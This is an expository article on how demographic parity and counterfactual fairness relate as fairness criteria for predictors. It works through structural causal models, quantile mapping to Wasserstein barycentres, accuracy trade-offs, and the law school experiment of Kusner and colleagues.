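# Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity: how the two criteria relate, and how maximum mean discrepancy measures parity

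## Predictors, sensitive groups and causal models

Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are two criteria for judging whether a predictor treats groups of people fairly. A predictor is a rule that uses facts about a person to make a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay, how often a driver will crash, or how well an applicant will do at university. Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group, such as each race or sex. Counterfactual fairness requires each person's prediction to be the same as it would have been had that person belonged to another group. Researchers have disagreed in print over whether the two criteria are equivalent. Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions, measures how far predictions depart from demographic parity.

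According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the psychologist Richard Darlington stated a version of demographic parity in 1971 as a condition on correlations in educational testing, and Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy imposed it on machine-learned classifiers in 2009. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

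### Scores, decisions and independence

Suppose a law school wants to rank its applicants. Its file on each one contains a sensitive attribute A, such as race, coded 0 or 1 for two groups, and other features X, such as an admission test score and college grades. The school wants to predict the outcome Y, the grade average the applicant would earn in the first year. It fits a rule, called the predictor, to the records of past students and applies it to the new applicants. Ŷ denotes both the predictor and its output. U denotes whatever shaped the applicant's record but is missing from the file, such as a good teacher or a bad night before the test.

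Y may not accurately measure the outcome we want to predict. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a city tries to predict crime, using arrest records as Y. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so Y partly measures policing, and a predictor that matched Y perfectly would still mispredict crime.

Ŷ can be a numerical score or a yes-or-no decision. The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to apply a threshold, such as making an offer to everyone who scores above 70. Real decisions often involve more. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that one applicant's first-year average has little to do with another's, whereas applicants compete for a limited number of places. Silva, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, concedes that its abstract conflated the two terms.

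Demographic parity is based on statistical independence. Two quantities are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size, and 30 percent of all applicants score above 70. If the share is 30 percent in each group, and the groups' shares also match at every other cut-off, the score Ŷ is independent of group membership A, written Ŷ ⊥ A. If the shares are 40 and 20 percent, a person's group and score each give information about the other.

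### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute fails

The obvious way to keep A out of the predictions is to leave it out of the inputs. Kusner and colleagues call this fairness through unawareness. Under this definition, a procedure is fair if it does not explicitly use A, so any predictor computed from X alone qualifies.

The predictors X contain information about the sensitive attribute A through features known as proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper from the lending company Upstart, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. A proxy can be informative for only a small part of the data. Sharma describes a yes-or-no feature that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. The feature reveals little about most people, but a flexible model can use it to single out exactly the members who have a 1.

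Weak proxies can also predict A well when combined. According to *Classification*, visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States, but the correlation was far too weak to identify anyone's gender. A browsing history includes visits to many such sites, which together predict gender much better. With enough features of this kind, A is redundant. If a model used A and an engineer deletes that column and retrains, the new model will recover the same information from the other columns and be nearly the same function.

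Deleting A can even create a disparity where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that sets prices by predicted accident rate. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars. Members of one race buy red cars more often for reasons unrelated to driving, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge them. An insurer that looks at both colour and race can correct for this, because a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a group where red is popular. In a linear version of the example, a regression on colour and race is equivalent to a regression on aggressive driving. So race affects the predictions based on colour alone but not those based on colour and race, which is confusing without a precise definition of "affect".

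### Structural causal models

A table of colours, races and accidents does not show which causes which. Causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*), and a structural causal model is one way to write down those assumptions. Kusner and colleagues take their definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has three parts: background variables U, which no observed variable causes; observed variables V; and one function for each observed variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables that affect it.

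A small model of the law school's admission test needs just one equation of interest:

X = 70 − 10A + U

The numbers are invented. Someone in group 0 scores 70 plus U, and being in group 1 lowers the score by 10 points. U averages zero and is independent of A. The 10-point drop might come from worse schools or from the price of test preparation, and the equation combines all such causal paths.

A causal graph shows the same model without its equations, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the graph is A → X ← U, with a further arrow X → Ŷ if the predictor uses the test score. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following arrows, so X is a descendant of A and U is not. As in the red car example, a predictor that uses X alone is also a descendant of A, which is why unawareness fails. With Ŷ = X, the average prediction is 70 in group 0 and 60 in group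 1. The predictor Ŷ = X + 10A − 70 uses A, but it simplifies to U, whose distribution is the same in both groups.

An intervention on A replaces the equation that determines A with a fixed value, A = a, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(A = a). The value X would take for a person under this intervention is a potential outcome, X_a. In the example, everyone has two potential outcomes, X_0 = 70 + U and X_1 = 60 + U, but the file contains only the one for the person's actual group.

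Setting A sounds odd when A is race or sex, and some statisticians hold that only things an experimenter could in principle assign count as causes. Kusner and colleagues treat the intervention as shorthand for a combination of narrower changes, each perhaps feasible alone though not all at once. They mention experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which vary the race an employer perceives. The shorthand seems workable, but two analysts can agree on the equation and still have different combinations of changes in mind.

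Potential outcomes are easiest to connect to observed data under ignorability, the condition that A is independent of the potential outcomes (here, of X_0 and X_1 jointly). Ignorability holds in the example because U is independent of A, so the observed 10-point gap between the group averages is also the causal effect of A on the score.

Ignorability can fail through confounding, where something causes both A and X. If A is a person's first language, the region where they grew up may have shaped both their language and their schooling. Ignorability can also fail through selection. Suppose only people with a score of at least 60 apply. Every applicant from group 1 then has a U of at least 0, while people from group 0 apply with a U as low as −10. U therefore depends on A among applicants, even though it did not in the population, and the gap between the groups' average scores is smaller than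 10. Some definitions rule out part of the problem by assumption. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) takes all background variables to be mutually independent, so no hidden factor can link A to X. Kusner and colleagues do not build this into their definition. Either way, ignorability is an assumption about the world, and the data alone cannot confirm it because they never include both potential outcomes for one person.

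### One applicant, two groups

An applicant in group 1 scored 66, and we want to know what the score would have been had the applicant belonged to group 0. Kusner and colleagues answer such questions using Pearl's three-step procedure.

1. **Abduction.** Use the facts about the person to infer the background variables. Here 66 = 70 − 10 + U, so U = 6.
2. **Action.** Intervene on the sensitive attribute: replace its equation with A = 0.
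3. **Prediction.** Compute the remaining variables from the altered equations and the inferred background. The score becomes 70 − 0 + 6 = 76.

Abduction generally produces a probability distribution over U rather than a single number. If the file recorded only that the applicant scored 60 or more, the school could infer only that U is at least 0. The answer to the counterfactual question would then also be a distribution, here over scores of 70 or more.

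Changing the 1 in the applicant's file to a 0 and keeping the score of 66 describes a different person, because someone in group 0 with that score has U = −4, a weaker background. Kusner and colleagues use an example of this form to separate two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Suppose the predictor is Ŷ = U. The applicant and the person from group 0 with the same test score get predictions of 6 and −4, a difference of 10 that looks like discrimination. Counterfactual fairness instead compares the applicant with the same applicant in the other group, and the prediction is 6 both times.

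The figure of 76 looks firm because the equation, X = 70 − 10A + U, makes every person score exactly 10 points less in group 1 than in group 0. Silva warns that even experts misread equations of this type: the same one-dimensional error term serves for all of a person's potential outcomes, so any one of them determines the others. The group averages don't require this. Membership of group 1 might lower one person's score by 20 points and leave another's unchanged, with an average loss of 10. One should not read too much into U either, since Silva regards labels for it such as a "grit index" as mostly a teaching aid.

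### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels by how much one has to assume to answer them. Association covers what one can learn from seeing, with expressions of the form P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. Intervention covers doing, with expressions such as P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a case whose outcome has already occurred. They are written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability of y had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and the outcome was y′.

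| Level | Question about the admission test | Answer under X = 70 − 10A + U |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What is the average score of people in group 1? | 60 |
| Intervention | What would the average score be if someone set A to 1 for everybody? | 60 |
| Counterfactual | What would the applicant with A = 1 and X = 66 have scored with A = 0? | 76 |

The two answers of 60 agree because A is ignorable in this model. With confounding they could differ.

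Information from one level can be used to answer questions at lower levels but not at higher ones, however much data is collected. Pearl notes that a shop's sales records do not show what would happen if the owner doubled the price, since customers would react to the change and earlier price rises may have come about in other circumstances. A randomised drug trial can show what the drug does on average, but not how a particular patient who took it would have fared without it, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug from that patient.

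Silva puts demographic parity on the first level and counterfactual fairness on the third. Demographic parity depends only on the joint distribution of Ŷ and A, so anyone with enough predictions and group labels can check it, up to sampling error. Counterfactual fairness depends on what a predictor would have produced for a person if that person had belonged to another group, and working this out requires a causal model.

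Kusner and colleagues reject the middle-level requirement that predictions have the same distribution under do(A = 0) as under do(A = 1), because it constrains only an average effect. A predictor could meet it while treating half the people much worse for belonging to group 1 and the other half much better, since the two effects would cancel. Ruling that out requires claims about individuals, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge are in part conjecture, because infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable. The law school could test whether group 1 scores 10 points lower on average, but not whether this applicant would have scored 76.

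## Demographic parity: the same distribution of predictions in every group

For a yes-or-no decision, demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group. If Ŷ = 1 means an offer of a place, the law school satisfies parity when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The absolute difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap.

The "four-fifths rule" in United States employment guidelines is a looser version of demographic parity. An employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Hiring 40 percent of one group and 33 percent of the other passes the test, but 40 and 30 percent fails because the ratio is 0.75. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, trace the rule to guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission introduced in 1978. The threshold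 is only a rule of thumb, but they cite research showing that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint.

### Equal averages and equal distributions

When predictions are scores, mean parity requires every group to have the same average score, and distributional parity requires every group to have the same distribution of scores. The names vary between papers. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses "statistical parity" for equal averages, while *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) uses "strong demographic parity" for equal distributions.

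For yes-or-no decisions the distinction disappears, as Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, point out. The average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is just the share of 1s, and that share fixes the whole distribution. For scores the distinction matters. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 5 in group 0 and 10 in group 1. Mean parity holds. These are the shares of each group that score above three possible thresholds:

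| Threshold | Group 0, N(50, 5²) | Group 1, N(50, 10²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

At a threshold of 60, members of group 1 pass about seven times as often. At 40, group 0 passes more often, and at 50 there is no gap. An auditor who checked only the averages, or only a threshold of 50, would find nothing wrong. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) criticizes the usual gap measures because a gap of zero is necessary but not sufficient for parity, and because the gap changes with the threshold. Mean parity is popular partly because it is convenient. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers often constrain the average score because constraints on yes-or-no decisions are difficult to impose during training.

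Distributional parity removes the dependence on the threshold. Let F_a(t), the cumulative distribution function of group a, be the share of the group with a score of t or less. A threshold τ selects everyone who scores above it, so the selection rate in group a is 1 − F_a(τ). If the groups have the same score distribution, then F_0(τ) = F_1(τ) for every τ, and the selection rates are equal at every threshold. Conversely, if the selection rates are equal at every threshold, the groups have the same score distribution, because a cumulative distribution function determines the distribution. This assumes that the school applies the same threshold to everyone.

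One can measure a departure from distributional parity by computing the gap in selection rates at each threshold and reporting the largest or the average gap. For the two bell curves, the largest gap is about 16 percentage points, at thresholds near 43 and 57, and the average over all thresholds from 0 to 100 is about 4. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the average gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that scores have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Maximum mean discrepancy also compares whole distributions, but uses a kernel.

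### Quantile mapping

Suppose the school already has a predictor, which gives each applicant a preliminary score ȳ, and the groups' score distributions differ. Quantile mapping produces distributional parity without retraining. It takes two steps:

1. Find the applicant's rank within their own group, F_a(ȳ).
2. Read off the score at that rank in a distribution common to all groups.

The common distribution can be that of all applicants pooled together. If F is the pooled cumulative distribution function, its inverse F⁻¹ (the quantile function) turns a rank back into a score, and the new prediction is

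ŷ = F⁻¹(F_a(ȳ))

This works because, without ties, the ranks within a group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. Applying F⁻¹ to these ranks gives every group the distribution F.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) uses this method as a benchmark. Its prose describes the operation correctly, but its printed listing inverts the wrong function, applying the inverse of F_a to a score when that inverse takes a rank. The formula above follows Silva. The paper also gives a simpler version for scores that follow a bell curve in each group, which subtracts the group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then rescales to the pool's average and standard deviation.

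The alternative to pooling is to average the groups' quantile functions:

ŷ = Σ_s p_s F_s⁻¹(F_a(ȳ))

Here p_s is the share of applicants who belong to group s. We find the score at the applicant's rank in each group and average these scores, weighting each by p_s. The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions, a kind of midpoint between them.

In the following invented example, the groups are the same size. Preliminary scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100 in group 0 and from 40 to 80 in group 1.

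| Rank within group | Group 0, before | Group 1, before | Both groups, pooled form | Both groups, barycentre form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 44 | 48 | 54 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 90% | 96 | 76 | 92 | 86 |

An applicant from group 1 with a score of 76 is ahead of 90 percent of that group. The applicant at the same rank in group 0 has a score of 96. The barycentre form gives both of them 86, halfway between their scores. The pooled form gives both 92, because all the original scores above 80 came from group 0, so the top of the pool contains only that group's scores.

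Both forms achieve parity, but the barycentre form changes the scores less. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues prove in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) that the barycentre form has the lowest mean squared error of any predictor that satisfies distributional parity. The proof assumes that the preliminary scores are the best possible predictions from X and A, and that their distribution in each group has a density. In the example, the barycentre form moves every score by exactly 10 points, so the mean squared change is 100, compared with about 117 for the pooled form.

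Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula using salaries. Suppose the majority is 80 percent of candidates, and two candidates with the same rank in their groups have market salaries of $96,000 (majority) and $76,000 (minority). Under the formula, both receive $92,000, so the pair's combined salary is $12,000 above the market total. Chzhen and colleagues present this as the potential extra cost of fairness. But a workforce with the same make-up as the candidates has four majority members for each minority member, so four cuts of $4,000 offset one raise of $16,000 and the total wage bill does not change.

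Instead of minimising squared error, Jiang and colleagues look for the mapping that flips the fewest yes-or-no decisions, averaged over all thresholds. The best target distribution is then a Wasserstein-1 barycentre. With two groups of unequal size, this is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's scores change. The choice of what to minimise can therefore affect whose scores change.

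Quantile mapping needs scores and group labels but not outcomes, so the school could calibrate it on applicants whose grades it will never see. Chzhen and colleagues add a little random noise to break ties and bound the remaining disparity for any data distribution and any preliminary predictor. If the smaller group has 10,000 applicants for calibration, the largest gap at any threshold averages at most 6 percentage points.

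The method also needs to know each new applicant's group, which is a more awkward requirement. According to Lee and colleagues, European Union law forbids insurers from using gender to set prices. Predictors can achieve parity without using A as an input, but *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) constructs a large family of such predictors and concludes that none of them fits an intuitive understanding of fairness.

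Parity can also be imposed only in part. According to *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), the best trade-off between squared error and disparity moves each group part of the way to the barycentre. In the table above, moving halfway reduces the gap between counterparts from 20 points to 10, with a quarter of the mean squared change that a full move requires. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires the groups to share only the part of the distribution above a chosen level, which might suit a school that makes offers only to high scorers. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) applies the barycentre form separately at each value of a latent variable, such as ability, which is stricter than overall parity.

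### The cost in accuracy

If the outcome itself is more common in one group, a predictor that satisfies parity has to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound for yes-or-no predictions: under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. (A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.)

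A bank that approves the same share of borrowers in every group cannot predict repayment perfectly if the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 60 percent of borrowers in group 0 repay their loans and 40 percent in group 1 do, and the bank approves a share r of each group. Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the repayment rate only if some decisions are wrong, so the error rate is at least the difference between the two. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |0.6 − r| + |0.4 − r|, which is never less than 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 10 percent or more.

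The bound does not determine how the errors are divided between the groups. If the bank approves 60 percent of each group, it could be right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about 20 percent of group 1. If group 1 is a tenth of all borrowers, the overall error rate is 2 percent. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error rate can be small even when the error rate for a minority group is large.

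For scores, Chzhen and colleagues give an exact formula for the smallest increase in mean squared error that parity requires. It is the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein-2 distances from the groups' distributions to their barycentre, which is the 100 in the worked example. In practice, the increase in error can be modest. On law school data, Rosenblatt and Witter report a root mean squared error of 0.881 for a linear model that uses every feature, including race and gender, and 0.921 for the quantile-mapping benchmark. A model without race and gender had an error of 0.933, and its predictions still differed by group. Silva sees fundamental problems with this experiment, so the figures are at best a rough guide.

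Parity also conflicts with calibration, which requires that within each group, 70 percent of the people with a predicted probability of 70 percent turn out to have Y = 1, and likewise for every other predicted value. The average score in a calibrated group therefore equals its base rate. If the base rates differ, so do the average scores, and even mean parity fails, as Kleinberg and colleagues show. Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, finds that adding a penalty for the demographic parity gap during training can change which decision is optimal for a person, whereas adding a calibration penalty does not.

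### Careless selection

Parity controls how many members of each group a firm selects, but not which ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues base their best-known objection on this in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). A firm that wants to justify future discrimination could deliberately choose unqualified members of a group, then cite their failures. A less malicious firm could cause the same damage by choosing at random. They also describe a milder case from hiring, in which firms whose auditors count minority interviews hold enough of them but take less care to invite the strongest minority candidates.

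Suppose 30 percent of each group is qualified and a firm hires 30 percent of each. It hires exactly the qualified people in group 0 but chooses at random in group 1. Demographic parity holds, but everyone hired from group 0 is qualified, compared with 30 percent of those hired from group 1, and 70 percent of the qualified people in group 1 are rejected. Requiring the same distribution of scores in both groups would not prevent this, because the firm could assign group 1's scores at random from group 0's distribution.

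This objection is decisive against parity as a complete definition of fairness, but weaker against parity as one requirement among several. Drawing lots is very inaccurate (in the example it gets 42 percent of group 1 wrong), so a firm that looks for the most accurate predictor satisfying parity has no reason to do it. Quantile mapping also keeps people in the same order within each group after the correction as before, which Rosenblatt and Witter propose as a separate goal for fair algorithms. But if the preliminary scores rank one group badly, perhaps because the predictor saw few examples from that group, quantile mapping preserves the bad ranking, and the firm selects poorly from that group even though it did not mean to be careless.

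Dwork and colleagues also note that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. A firm could hire half of all men, half of all women, and half of each of two races by hiring only the men of one race and the women of the other. Lee and colleagues show a less extreme case using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. Training for parity between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants reduced the gap between those two groups, but left disparities by gender and between the ethnic groups inside the non-Caucasian category. Requiring parity for every combination of attributes would fix this, but each added attribute makes the groups smaller.

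### Parity when the labels are biased

The loss of accuracy described above is measured against the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from the researcher Reuben Binns in which women appear less likely than men to repay loans. One possible reason is that lenders quietly allow men to pay late, so equally reliable borrowers end up with different credit histories. Suppose half of each group is truly reliable, but the records show 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women repaying on time. Measured against these records, any predictor that satisfies parity has error rates for men and women that add up to at least 10 percentage points. Yet a predictor that correctly identified every reliable borrower would satisfy parity, so requiring accuracy on the records here means reproducing the lenders' favouritism.

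This defence of parity holds only if the measurement is biased and the groups are alike in what the decision-maker wants to measure. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) likewise recommends parity when the label is untrustworthy and calls it misleading when the underlying base rates differ. Neither condition is easy to check, because checking would require the same data whose accuracy is in dispute.

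The other reason in Binns's example is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. Here the records are accurate and the groups do differ. One can still defend parity by arguing that the difference is unjust and that nobody should be disadvantaged by circumstances they did not choose. Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct this view as a rule that, if groups have the same innate potential, one should enforce parity if and only if measurement error or unjust social conditions produce the differences between them. Applying the rule requires a theory of justice, because people disagree about which conditions are unjust. One of the paper's examples is reading bedtime stories to children, which may be more customary in some cultures than in others. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the rule as a general principle, and conclude that whether the differences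 are just does not by itself settle whether to enforce parity.

Demographic parity equalizes the groups' rates without correcting any individual's record. If the bank applies quantile mapping to scores based on the biased credit histories, it will approve women and men at the same rate, but the women whose lenders refused them extra time will still rank below the other women.

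## Counterfactual fairness: the same prediction had the person belonged to another group

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness with one equation. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and group a,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′.

The equation compares two predictions for the same person, who has features x and belongs to group a. Both sides condition on these facts, and abduction uses them to infer the person's background variables U. On the left, Ŷ_a(U) is the prediction that follows from U when A keeps its actual value. On the right, Ŷ_a′(U) is the prediction that follows from the same U after an intervention sets A to a′ and changes every feature that depends on A.

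In the model X = 70 − 10A + U, the applicant from group 1 who scored 66 would have scored 76 in group 0. The predictor Ŷ = X gives 66 in the actual world and 76 in the counterfactual one, so it is not counterfactually fair. The predictor Ŷ = X + 10A gives 76 in both. Every other applicant's prediction also stays the same when the group changes, because X + 10A always equals 70 + U, which does not depend on A.

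The applicant's file may leave U uncertain, in which case each side of the equation is a distribution of predictions, so the equation has to hold for every y. The two distributions must match, but the two predictions can still differ. Suppose the school decides on the applicant by tossing a coin, with a separate toss in each world. The chance of an offer is one half in both worlds, so the decision is counterfactually fair, although the two tosses disagree half the time. Kusner and colleagues state a stricter version, which requires the two predictions to be equal with probability 1. They prefer the weaker one, partly because it is unclear whether an independent source of randomness would be unfair.

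A predictor can be counterfactually fair without being accurate, as when a coin flip is used to predict grades. An accurate predictor can also be unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a bank that predicts loan defaults in a world where prejudiced employers reject qualified members of one group, and people without jobs default more often. A qualified person rejected by such an employer would have had a job, and a lower chance of default, in the other group, so a predictor that was always right about defaults would violate counterfactual fairness.

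### Functions of non-descendants

A short lemma turns the definition into a recipe: any function of variables that are not descendants of A is counterfactually fair.

Any function of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. To prove this, let W be a non-descendant of A. The intervention replaces only the equation for A. A does not appear in the equation for W or any of its direct or indirect causes, because otherwise a chain of arrows would lead from A to W. So for each value of U, W is the same whether we set A to a or to a′. Any function g(W) is then the same too, so its distribution given X = x and A = a is the same on both sides of the definition. The same argument applies to a function of several non-descendants.

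No observed variable causes the background variables U, so they are non-descendants of A and every function of them is fair. Causes of A are also non-descendants, so the lemma lets a predictor use a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race. If that seems wrong, Kusner and colleagues suggest adding the mother's race to the sensitive attributes. Silva stresses that the definition does not require this, because choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement made before any calculation.

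The lemma gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. The predictor X + 10A uses both A and a descendant of A, but their effects cancel. Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary regression can find such a combination by itself. In the linear version of the red car example, A is race, U is aggressive driving, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU, and the accident rate is Y = γU. A least-squares regression of Y on X alone gives a multiple of X, which changes with race. A regression on X and A together gives

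Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The second term removes exactly what race contributed to X.

This works only because race has no effect on accidents. If discrimination also changes the outcome, so that Y = γU + ηA, the same regression gives Ŷ = γU + ηA, and changing a person's group changes the prediction by η. Giving the predictor access to A can therefore remove unfairness or reproduce it, depending on how A affects Y.

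### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to obtain usable non-descendants, with stronger assumptions at each level.

Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of A, so the analyst has to know which features lie downstream of A but needs no equations. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) starts from the same lemma but covers the case where even the graph is incomplete. In practice, few features, if any, may qualify for Level 1, because race and sex influence so much of a person's record. Silva objects to Rosenblatt and Witter's use of unawareness as a stand-in for Level 1, because unawareness drops only A, while Level 1 also drops its descendants.

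At Level 2, the analyst uses knowledge of the subject to postulate latent variables U that cause the observed features. The features also vary randomly, so a person's features x and group a give only a probability distribution over the latent variables, P(U | x, a). A test score that depends on race cannot be an input to the predictor at this level, but it can be used to infer U.

Level 3 assumes that each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes plus an error term:

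V_i = f_i(pa_i) + e_i

Here pa_i stands for the direct causes of V_i. Subtracting f_i(pa_i) from the observed value leaves the error e_i, which becomes an input to the predictor. The admission test model has this form, and subtracting 70 − 10A from a score leaves U. Level 3 extracts the most information from the file, but it requires the analyst to assume that a person's error term would be the same in every group, which no data can confirm.

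### The FairLearning algorithm

FairLearning, the training procedure that Kusner and colleagues propose, takes a dataset and a causal model. It produces a predictor g_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, whose only inputs are U and the observed non-descendants of A.

1. For each past student, draw m samples of the background variables from P(U | x, a). When this distribution has no simple formula, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a general sampling method, can approximate it.
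2. Replace the student's record with m copies, each containing one of the sampled values of U.
3. Choose the θ that minimises the average loss, such as squared error, between g_θ and the recorded outcomes.
4. For a new applicant, draw samples of U from P(U | x, a) in the same way and report the average of g_θ over them.

At Level 3 the file determines the error terms, so the school computes one residual per feature instead of sampling. At either level the school needs each person's group to infer U, since a score of 66 means something different in each group. But g_θ never receives A or any descendant of A. The recorded outcomes, which may be biased, affect only how much weight g_θ gives to its permitted inputs.

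The algorithm does not check the causal model. Later methods have tried to assume less causal structure. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, skip the latent variables and train a neural network to generate the features each person would have had in the other group. They penalise the squared difference between the predictions for the actual and the generated features. They prove that if A affects a single feature, and that feature always rises or always falls as its background variable increases, the data narrow its counterfactual value to two candidates. Training guards against the worse of the two. The guarantee also requires that no hidden factor confounds A with the feature, given the other observed covariates.

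### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, admission test (LSAT) score, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and first-year average in law school. They used the other data to predict the first-year average, training on 80 percent of the students and testing on the rest.

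"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that race and sex affect every observed feature in its law school data, which rules out Level 1. For Level 2, it adds a latent variable called knowledge, which has a standard normal distribution. In this model, GPA and first-year average are normally distributed, with means that depend linearly on knowledge, race and sex. The LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm of its mean depends on the same three variables. For Level 3, the paper regresses GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex and uses the two residuals as inputs.

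| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |

The errors of the two fair predictors are about 6 and 5 percent larger than the full model's. The comparison leaves out a constant prediction, so we can't tell how much of the features' predictive value the fair predictors kept, even though the increases in error look small.

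Kusner and colleagues then checked whether the two baselines were unfair. They treated the fitted Level 2 model as true, used it to simulate students with their actual race or sex and with an altered one, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Altering race shifted the predictions of the full model and, to a smaller extent, those of the unaware model. Altering sex made little difference to either because sex had almost no effect in the fitted equations, where the weights for men and women were 0.93 and 1.06 on GPA and 1.1 for both on the LSAT.

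All of this assumes that the causal model is correct. Kusner and colleagues defend the design by arguing that researchers normally test causal methods on simulations from an assumed model, to see how they perform with limited data. Such simulations are a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but they don't show that the latent variable measures knowledge. The model makes knowledge independent of race and sex by assumption. If one group had worse schools and had learned less, the race weights would account for the difference, and "knowledge" would be closer to a student's standing among others of the same race and sex. The paper's second case study, of 38,609 police stops of men in New York, has a latent variable labelled "Criminality" that is also independent of race by assumption. Kusner and colleagues disclaim any solid theoretical basis for that model.

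### Flipping the attribute

Many researchers use a simpler test that needs no causal model. They change A in the data, leave X as it is, and check whether the prediction changes. *Fairness-enhancing mixed effects deep learning improves fairness* (Nguyen, Wang and Montillo, 2023) defines counterfactual fairness as this test, with all other covariates held constant.

Write f(x, a) for the prediction given features x and group a. The flip test compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′). Counterfactual fairness compares f(x, a) with f(x_a′, a′), where x_a′ stands for the features the person would have had in the other group. For the applicant with a score of 66, the two tests disagree about both of the predictors discussed above:

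| Predictor | Actual (A = 1, X = 66) | Flipped (A = 0, X = 66) | Counterfactual (A = 0, X = 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X | 66 | 66 | 76 |
| Ŷ = X + 10A | 76 | 66 | 76 |

The first predictor passes the flip test although it is counterfactually unfair, and the second fails although it is counterfactually fair. Any predictor that does not use A passes, so the test detects only violations of fairness through unawareness. The flip test and counterfactual fairness are guaranteed to agree only when A affects none of the features.

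Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, turn the flip test into a correction. They query a trained model twice, once with each value of the attribute, and report the average:

f̂(x) = ½(f(x, 0) + f(x, 1))

The paper describes its use of the word "counterfactual" as purely operational. On three standard datasets, the method reduced the demographic parity gap by up to 38 percent and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. The paper proves that the method achieves parity exactly if the features X are independent of group membership A. This condition is demanding because it rules out proxies for A, and the paper acknowledges that all three datasets violate it.

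Without that condition, averaging can make a fair predictor unfair. Applied to X + 10A, it gives X + 5. The original predictor was counterfactually fair and had an average of 70 in both groups. The new one is not counterfactually fair, and its group averages are 75 and 65. Arévalo and Oliva write that the method cannot introduce new fairness violations. They cite a bound on the gap in average score between groups among people with the same outcome. The bound cannot be right in general, because it equals zero for every model that ignores A, and such a model can still have a gap if the features differ between groups.

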